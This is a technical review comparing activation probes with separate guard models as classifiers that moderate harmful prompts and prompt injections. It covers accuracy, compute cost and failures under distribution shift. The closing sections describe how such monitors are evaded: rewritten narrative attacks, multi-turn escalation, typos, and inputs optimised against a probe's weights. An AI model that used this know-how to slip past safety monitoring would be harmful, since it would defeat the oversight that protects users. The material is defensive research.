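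The reduction in computation therefore depends on which model supplies the activations, and in neither case is it a factor of four. If a service runs a separate model just for SIREN, it uses about 2% less computation than it would with a guard model of the same size. If SIREN uses the served model's activations, it needs only about 28 million operations for its own small network, roughly 37,000 times fewer than the guard model.

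Jiao and colleagues got their best average F1 by combining SIREN classifiers on three different models. The ensemble scored 87.7, one point above the best single classifier. At most one of the three models can be the one already serving users, so the service would have to run the other two for moderation alone.

### Anthropic's 2025 comparison

Accuracy comparisons are easiest to interpret when the probe and the guard model are trained on the same examples. Otherwise, the one whose training data better match the test set has an advantage regardless of its design. The two share training examples in Anthropic's studies, the comparisons with WildGuard, and some of McKenzie and colleagues' tests, but not in SIREN's main comparison.

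In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained every classifier on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and the rest were harmless. The probes used the activations of the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The guard models were four smaller models from the same family, which cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the largest one.

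The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous questions that the team had disguised, sometimes with methods that did not appear in training. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers and had led a model to give a harmful answer. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so false positive rates were probably much higher than on ordinary traffic.

The team scored the classifiers by log-space AUROC, as He and colleagues did. This measure averages the share of harmful prompts caught over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. A classifier that catches 40% of harmful prompts at false positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, and 80% between 1% and 10%, scores 60%. The range from 0.1% to 1% gets half the weight in this score but less than 1% in ordinary AUC. The team preferred this measure to the catch rate at a single false positive rate,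 which was too noisy.

| Classifier | Cost relative to the served model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% (illustrative) | below the 0.6% guard model |
| Probe, maximum of a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% guard models |
| Probe after an appended question | 3% | between the 2% and 9% guard models |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about equal to the 25% guard model |

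(The study's summary puts the retrained layer slightly ahead of the 25% guard model, while its results section calls the two similar.)

### Retraining only the last layer

A retrained last layer is a compromise between a probe and a guard model. It works as follows.

1. The served model processes the prompt, followed by a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information.
2. At the last layer, the computation branches. The original layer continues to serve the user, and a separately trained version of it takes the same input.
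3. The trained version predicts the next word of an answer that begins "The dialog was". The relative probabilities of "harmful" and "not" give the score.

The original layer is unchanged, so the classifier does not affect the served model's replies. The trained version processes the whole prompt, so it requires about as much computation as adding one layer to the model. Unlike a linear probe, it can use attention to combine information from different tokens in a way that suits the task.

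Retraining more layers brought little benefit. Results for 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers showed no clear trend beyond the variation between training runs. The earlier layers had apparently already extracted most of the useful information, which supports the claim about accuracy.

On data like the training data, the partly retrained models had a much higher loss than fully trained guard models that matched them on the test set. A developer who looked only at that loss would have ranked them with much smaller guard models. The team's explanation is that a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, even if it fits the training data less closely.

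Anthropic does not publish the size or structure of its models, so several of the compute figures are only illustrative. The 4.25% for a retrained layer would fit 3% for the appended question plus 1.25% for one layer out of 80. The question's share also depends on prompt length, since its length of about 90 words, or perhaps 120 tokens, is 3% of a 4,000-token prompt but 30% of a 400-token one.

The team trained each guard model on an amount of data proportional to its size, and says that longer training or distillation from a larger model could make the small ones more competitive. The red-teamers had attacked other models and didn't know about any of these classifiers. Probes could do worse against people who target them directly, in part because they are part of the model under attack.

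In Anthropic's 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues improved the probe by training it for streaming and using all layers. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of WildChat, the probe let through fewer stored attacks than their smallest guard model and almost matched the guard model they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Comparisons with WildGuard

Han, Rao and colleagues trained the guard model WildGuard on WildGuardMix. Two groups trained probes on the same dataset, which allows a similar comparison with public data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used their prototype method and averaged F1 over eight sets of prompts. Meyoyan and Del Corro used the self-attention version of their token-and-layer probe.

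| Probe | Test data | F1 of the probe | F1 of WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, OLMo2 7B | eight sets of prompts | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Prototypes, Llama 8B | eight sets of prompts | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Prototypes, Mistral 7B | eight sets of prompts | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| Prototypes, Qwen3 8B | eight sets of prompts | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Self-attention, Llama 3.2 3B | WildGuardMix | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Self-attention, Llama 3.2 3B | ToxicChat | 72.9 | 70.8 |

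WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the Mistral row comes closest to isolating the effect of fine-tuning a whole model. In that row, fine-tuning adds 1.4 points. The choice of probed model matters more, since the prototype method scores more than four points higher on OLMo2 than on Qwen3. A company cannot easily choose the model it serves to suit moderation, so the best row overstates what a typical service could expect.

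The OLMo2 prototype classifier's lead over WildGuard also depends heavily on one dataset. It scores 6.4 points higher on ToxicChat, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in their averages. On each of the other seven datasets, the two score within two points of each other.

The other guard models in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests were trained on different data and did worse than WildGuard. Granite Guardian averaged 85.6, Llama Guard 3 79.6 and ShieldGemma 73.1. These gaps are weaker evidence for probes because both the training data and the method differ. Meyoyan and Del Corro similarly describe their own comparisons across datasets as indicative rather than controlled.

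A small specialised classifier can compete strongly with probes when the training and test data come from the same dataset. ToxicChat-T5, which has 780 million parameters, reached an F1 of 82.2 on ToxicChat. Meyoyan and Del Corro's self-attention probe, also trained on ToxicChat, scored 84.5 on the same test, and 86.2 when used with GPT-OSS-20B. Their simpler scoring gate scored 80.5 on Llama, below ToxicChat-T5, but it would not have required a separate model.

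F1 scores give little information about how a classifier performs at a strict threshold. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that their method flags about 1% of benign prompts, ten times the false-positive rate at which Anthropic compares its classifiers. A developer can raise the threshold to flag fewer of them, but the published F1 scores don't show how many harmful prompts the method would then miss.

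### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared probes with two kinds of guard model. They fine-tuned some models on the same roughly 8,000 synthetic conversations used to train the probes, to test whether a probe can learn as much from the same examples. They gave other models only written instructions, to test whether a developer needs training examples at all.

The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on six unfamiliar datasets, about the same as guard models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They beat a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B and the models with one billion parameters. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better than the probes. The fine-tuned 8B model also beat the fine-tuned 12B model, so size alone does not determine how well a guard model performs.

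At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best guard model caught 55%, even though the AUC scores were similar. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the guard models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend the probes as a first stage, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable because a flag only leads to further checks.

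The task is easier than live monitoring because the team removed conversations that GPT-4o, which assigned the labels, marked as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. In a shorter account of the study, the team reports that people agreed with the labels 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. People's judgements of what counts as high-stakes therefore differed considerably even among these clearer cases.

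Kramár and colleagues compared their Gemini probes only with prompted models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro received a written description of cyber misuse, while the probes were trained on labelled examples. The probes roughly matched these models. This compares two practical options, but it does not show that a probe would match a version of Flash fine-tuned on the same data.

### SIREN and open guard models

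Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models built from the same general-purpose models. For example, they trained SIREN on the activations of Qwen3-4B and compared it with the version of Qwen3Guard that the Qwen team had fine-tuned from the same model. The table shows F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes and over seven datasets, so the scores are not directly comparable with the WildGuard scores above.

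| General model | SIREN | Guard model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

Even when the underlying models are matched, their training differs. SIREN was trained on the training portions of all seven datasets, while the guard models ran as released. SIREN could therefore learn each dataset's distinction between harmful and harmless text.

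More than half of SIREN's 3.3-point lead over the 4B Qwen guard model comes from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where SIREN scores 91.2 and the guard model 78.3. Without that dataset, the lead is 1.7 points. A mismatch between Qwen's and OpenAI's moderation policies could explain much of the gap on that dataset, because the Qwen team's results there rise by more than 12 points when controversial prompts count as safe. On ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, both Qwen guard models score higher than SIREN.

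SIREN has similar precision and recall on every dataset, whereas the smallest Qwen guard model catches 95% of harmful items in one dataset and 63% in another. Jiao and colleagues suggest this is because general-purpose models learn a consistent concept of harm, which fine-tuning for safety can distort. A simpler explanation for SIREN's balance is that it was trained on examples from every dataset.

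They also trained SIREN on the internals of the guard models themselves, using the same datasets, which gives better evidence about the activations. SIREN's average F1 was 87.6 on the 4B Qwen guard model and 87.1 on the 8B Llama one, each less than a point above its score on the general-purpose version. So with the training data and classifier design held fixed, specialised moderation training improved the activations only slightly. Most of SIREN's lead over the guard models must come from its own training data, its use of all layers, or both.

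SIREN also caught more harmful reasoning than Qwen3Guard-Stream when both scored texts during generation, although SIREN was not trained on partial texts. This test measured only the share of harmful texts caught, at the end of the first harmful passage and up to 256 tokens later. A classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score, so the test cannot show which system is better without false positive rates for both.

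The SIREN paper's claim of "250× fewer" parameters applies only to training. For Qwen3-4B, SIREN trains about 14 million parameters, whereas fine-tuning a guard model adjusts all four billion. Training takes six hours on one A100 data-centre GPU. Qwen3-4B's four billion parameters still have to run before SIREN can classify anything.

### What a separate guard model keeps

A guard model needs only text, so anyone can use one with any served model. A company that builds a product on another company's model through an API normally receives the response but not the activations. It could run a small open model on the same text and fit a probe to that model's activations, and the SIREN results suggest that this can be accurate. But the open model would have to process every exchange just for moderation, so this approach costs about as much to run as a guard model of the same size and is only cheaper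 to train.

A guard model can also stay in place when the served model changes, whereas a probe has to be refitted, but refitting takes little work. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' method needs one pass over as few as 1,000 training prompts and some calculations that can run on an ordinary CPU. McKenzie and colleagues adapted their probes to new data rather than to a new model, and raised average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the target data and to more than 0.97 with 256. When the model changes, a developer can reuse old texts and labels.

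After fitting a probe to a new model, the developer has to choose a new threshold and repeat the tests, which for Anthropic's probe-based system included more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. A company that offers ten models has to fit and test ten probes, but could use one guard model for all ten. It would still have to check the guard model with each model, because different models write different responses.

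Researchers disagree about which kind of classifier adapts more easily to a new policy. Chrabąszcz and colleagues consider guard models inflexible because retraining one takes a lot of computing power and carefully prepared data, so most users rely on a few released models. Meyoyan and Del Corro argue that a guard model can reason about a text and generalise more broadly, while a probe cannot adapt without retraining. They think a dedicated guard model may remain necessary where threats change quickly.

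Both arguments can be right, depending on how the policy changes. If a developer can describe the change in a sentence, a guard model that takes the policy as input, such as Llama Guard, may apply the change immediately. The model may also fail to follow an instruction that conflicts with its training, so the developer has to test it. If the change is easier to show with examples than to describe, a probe may be quicker to update. Generating the examples from the new policy, as Anthropic does, would reduce the labelling work.

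A guard model may also be able to give reasons for its verdict, which can help a person review a flag or handle an appeal, whereas a probe produces only a score. Meyoyan and Del Corro reply that the served model can write the refusal once the probe has flagged a prompt, though they did not test this. Such a refusal may help the user, but the served model has no information about which features of the activations raised the score. Jiao and colleagues' method can score each token separately and highlight the ones that look most harmful, which shows a reviewer where to look but not which rule the text breaks. A guard model's written reasons can also be plausible without describing how the model reached its verdict.

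## Why probes fail on unfamiliar data, and what helps

If a probe has learned to detect something that merely accompanied harm in its training data, testing it on more examples from the same sources cannot reveal the mistake. The mistake appears under distribution shift, when the probe is used on text that differs from its training data. Live traffic always differs to some degree.

### The experiments in *False Sense of Security*

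Wang and colleagues argue that probes for harmful prompts learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness. They trained a support vector machine on the last token's activation at the last layer, using up to 500 prompts each from one harmless and one harmful dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across seven served models.

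| Test data | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same sources as in training | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (all harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (all harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (all harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

A probe on Gemma 3 27B caught 0% of the HarmBench prompts. Probes on larger served models did no better than probes on small ones.

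The team ran three further experiments to examine what the probes had learned. In one, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same pairs of datasets. These classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and mostly above 95%, so telling these datasets apart does not require a language model.

In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each harmful prompt but kept its grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the phrasing of the harmful dataset, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases correctly.

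The last experiment tested the probes on the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on instructional phrasing and trigger words. The problem persisted with other layers, other classifiers and models without assistant training.

### Was the probe at fault, or the training data?

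The experiments clearly show that these probes had not learned to detect harm. They are weaker evidence that probes cannot learn to, because the training data did not require it. A probe that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from would have made no mistakes in training. The data had no hard negatives, which are harmless examples with the phrasing or vocabulary of harmful ones. Wang and colleagues got 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data even at the first layer, where activations still mostly reflect individual words.

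The form of the prompts may explain why the probes missed so many attacks. Alpaca contains many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions contains mostly questions. A probe could separate the two by treating commands as harmless. It would then label most of AdvBench and HarmBench harmless, because the harmful requests there are mostly commands. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but it fits their results and their view that phrasing matters.

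The recovery after paraphrasing is also less informative than it seems, because every paraphrase was harmless. A probe that classified all unfamiliar text as harmless would have scored 100%, and these probes classified most unfamiliar text that way, including most of HarmBench. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have shown whether the probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

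Accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose that on new data every harmful prompt scores between 0.1 and 0.4 and every harmless one scores below 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 misses every harmful prompt, even though the ranking is perfect and a threshold of 0.07 would classify every prompt correctly. Accuracy on harmful prompts can therefore fall to 0% because the scores have shifted, even when the probe still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

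The published figures suggest that a shift in scores does not fully explain the failures. The Gemma probe that caught no HarmBench prompts flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly. Those Dolly prompts must have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch an attack would also have flagged at least 10.2% of Dolly. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. These nine failed to rank attacks above harmless prompts at low false positive rates, where a moderation service most needs the ranking to work.

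The served models did contain the missing information. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. Those datasets did not include XSTest or the harmless rewrites, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle the cases designed to mislead the probes.

A fairer test of what a probe can learn uses training data in which words do not reveal the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used all of XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones with the same alarming words. For example, it includes a question about killing a Python process and another about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterparts, after training it on the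 rest.

Across four served models, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they had learned something that word and character counts did not capture. But on 2,474 prompts from two other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

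A probe detects whatever separated the two classes in its training data. With prompts like those in XSTest, this can include some of a request's meaning, but we cannot tell how much from a good score on familiar data.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Two sources are very few for training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compiled 18 public datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. The harmful prompts include direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

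Fomin trained logistic regressions on the last token of the user's message and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets, so the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out validation trains on all datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for every dataset.

| Served model | AUC, sources mixed | AUC, dataset left out |
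|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The loss is between 8.0 and 16.5 points. For Llama, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores below a random harmless one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

These AUCs combine scores from many probes, one for each left-out dataset, and those scores may not be on the same scale. If one probe gives low scores to all its prompts and another gives high scores to all of its own, the combined ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. The best threshold for Llama ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. But ranking within single datasets also varied, with AUCs from 0.655 to 0.994 on the six datasets that contain both classes, so recalibration would help in some cases and not in others.

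Results for a given dataset were hard to predict. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Both had AUCs above 0.99 when tested on mixed sources, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the failure.

Probes may fail on unfamiliar data partly because activations reveal which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's last-layer activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so in training a probe can predict the labels of these prompts by recognising their dataset.

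When Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified an example's dataset, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets apparently also carry information about harm. In a test with a sparse autoencoder, removing the features whose weights depended most on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. None of seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

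Separate guard models also miss some attacks under these conditions. Fomin compared how many attacks the Llama probe and two guard models caught, setting the probe's threshold to match each guard model's false positive rate on harmless datasets. That rate was 3.0% for Llama Guard 3 and 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2, a smaller classifier for prompt attacks.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% |
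|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections in emails, code and tables | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret password | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100% | 11.5% |

Each guard model does best on the content it was built for. The probe covers more kinds of attack at the looser threshold, but at the stricter 0.4% threshold it catches fewer than half of the attacks in each row. Anthropic usually compares classifiers at an even stricter threshold, 0.1% of ordinary traffic.

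### Multi-turn and rewritten attacks on Gemini

Besides the long prompts on which several pooling rules failed, the Gemini study tested two other shifts, multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks. In a multi-turn attack, the conversation starts out harmless or ambiguous and becomes malicious over several turns. For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a narrative containing the same request, and an automatic check confirmed that the served model's answer was still harmful.

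| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.5% | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 20.9% | 33.9% | 13.1% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 26.3% | 42.5% | 11.5% |
| Rolling attention in training, MultiMax in use | 22.0% | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Linear, mean | 63.3% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
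| Linear, maximum of moving average | 5.4% | 14.2% | 75.4% |

Flash and the selected probe each miss 8.6% of the original short attacks. When the attacks are rewritten, Flash's miss rate more than doubles and the probe's rises fivefold. This supports Kramár and colleagues' view that language models handle unfamiliar text better than probes do, although the same probe design with MultiMax pooling nearly matches Flash. The moving-average probe misses the fewest attacks in the table, but it flags three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations, all of which discuss cybersecurity.

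The probes' training data included 41 multi-turn attacks, so this type of attack was not entirely new to them. The percentages in the last column match a test set of only 61 conversations, so the selected probe flagged seven and Flash flagged 12. That difference could easily be chance.

### More varied training data

Wang and colleagues and Fomin both tested probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and three of their test sets overlap, so we can roughly compare narrow and varied training data. For each result in Fomin's row, Fomin trained the probe on every dataset except the one in that column.

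| Training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| All of Fomin's other datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

Both kinds of error are lower with the larger collection, so the improvement cannot come from a change of threshold alone. The studies used different classifiers and token positions, and Fomin's probes had about a hundred times as many training examples, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

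Varied training data also helps most when some of it resembles the new data. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, and each was in the training data when Fomin tested the other. When Fomin left out both, the share of their prompts that the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. A developer who expects a new kind of attack will therefore gain more from a few examples of it than from many more of familiar kinds. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes improved noticeably after training on 32 labelled examples from the target data.

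### Hard negatives

The best evidence on hard negatives comes from work on prompt injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied models that use software tools to carry out tasks in simulated applications, such as banking or email. A probe checks each tool output for injected instructions. The harmless examples in the usual training data come from other points in the same attacked conversations, and they differ from the attacks in position and length as well as content.

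These differences are enough to pass the usual test. A classifier given only seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text lengths, reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications. Probes on the models' activations reached a similar 0.97 to 1.00, so their high scores did not show that they detected injections.

Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds of hard negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" is formatted like an injection but contains a harmless notice. The table shows how adding both kinds to the training data changed the median false positive rate across six open models, in familiar applications and at a threshold of 0.5. The last column covers harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. No probe had these instructions in its training data.

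| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Clean twins stop the probe from relying on position, and look-alikes stop it from relying on formatting, but neither does much to correct the other mistake. The drop in the last column suggests that the probe also learned something more general about injections.

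The gain did not lead to more missed attacks in familiar applications. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs and counted only the attacks that had misled the model. With the full set of additions, the median probe caught 95% of these attacks, compared with 91% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

In new applications, false positives stayed low, at 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, but detection became uneven. At the default threshold, the new probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, while a standard probe caught 95%. Much of this loss comes from lower scores overall, since the new probe still ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78). With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, hard negatives clearly improved detection for two of the six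 models and slightly reduced it for two others.

Hard negatives can remove a shortcut that the developer has identified, but data from a new application may contain others. The developer still needs harmless traffic from that application to set the threshold.

### An appended classification question

The third remedy is to append a short instruction through a cache fork, which changes the activations instead of the data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin examine which part of such an instruction helps on unfamiliar data. Both work at Zenity, which could sell such a monitor, but they used public datasets and open models, so others can check the results.

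They used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain attacks, and left out one dataset at a time. They ranked the attacks in each left-out dataset against a shared pool of harmless prompts and compared several appended texts of controlled length. The table gives the average change in AUC points relative to no appended text.

| Appended text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
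| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real class names. Asking for a classification seems to bring out the difference between harmful and harmless text even when the question does not mention harm. David and Fomin leave open whether it would do the same for other distinctions, such as the type of task.

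The class names matter more at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, naming the classes raised the average share of attacks caught from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma. Labeling the classes A and B instead lowered Llama's share to 22%. A service that needs few false alarms should name the real classes, although roughly half of the attacks would still get through.

Qwen gained little on either measure. David and Fomin suggest that its probe had less room for improvement, since its AUC was already about 0.94 without any appended text. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 30% of attacks, and naming the classes raised that to just 35%, so it could still have improved a lot on that measure. David and Fomin acknowledge that their explanation is only partial and that they ran Qwen in a different mode from Llama.

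The paper's explanation of why the question works has a similar problem. On Gemma, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts was different for almost every source of attacks, and appended text aligned these directions. On Llama, the directions were already well aligned without it, yet AUC improved the most, so something else must explain the gain.

For probes that pool over all tokens, the question itself matters less. Appending the malicious-or-benign question raised the AUC of a MultiMax probe on one layer of Gemma from 90.8 to 95.4 (out of 100), but appending the fact about the ocean raised it to 95.3. A developer who already appends text to stabilise the probe may gain little by making that text a question. All the benchmarks consist of chat messages, and David and Fomin do not claim that the benefit extends to long conversations or tool outputs.

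### When the served model changes

Activations also become unfamiliar when a developer replaces the served model, even if the text stays the same. To test whether a probe still works after such a change, Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1.

In the successor models, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. Geometry explains much of this. A probe responds only to movement along its own weights, so if the direction rotates by an angle θ, the probe still measures a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes, which is 96% at 17 degrees and 82% at 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept more of the separation than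 the angle alone would predict.

A developer may therefore be able to keep an old probe running while fitting a new one, as long as the new model comes from the same base model. The developer has to check the old threshold separately, because AUC does not measure whether it still fits. There is no reason to expect the old probe to work on a model trained from scratch, because that model may represent the same concepts along different directions.

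### Deliberate evasion

An attacker can deliberately look for differences from the training data that lower a probe's score. Some evidence suggests that probes withstand such attacks better than text-only classifiers do. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports this advantage at every level of attacker access. It also reports that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, which fits Anthropic's later finding that adding a probe improves an ensemble. On known jailbreak templates, the selected Gemini probe missed fewer attacks than prompted Gemini Flash did.

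But the probe, which beats Flash on fixed templates, does much worse than Flash on attacks that a language model has rewritten, and ordinary typos near the end of a message can weaken a probe that reads a single token. Kale and Vishwanath also cite research in which attackers who knew about a probe found inputs that made the activations look harmless. A linear probe is easy to attack for someone with access to its weights, because they only need to lower one weighted sum. Users of a commercial service don't have that access and learn only whether the service refused.

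These results come from different attackers, models and policies, so they do not show whether probes or text classifiers are harder to evade. Anthropic's red-teaming is the most realistic test so far, but the attackers faced a probe combined with a language model, so the result is weak evidence about a probe alone. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They suggest combining probes with measures that act on users instead of single prompts. An attacker usually has to send many failed attempts before finding a way past a probe, and a service that keeps records can detect them.
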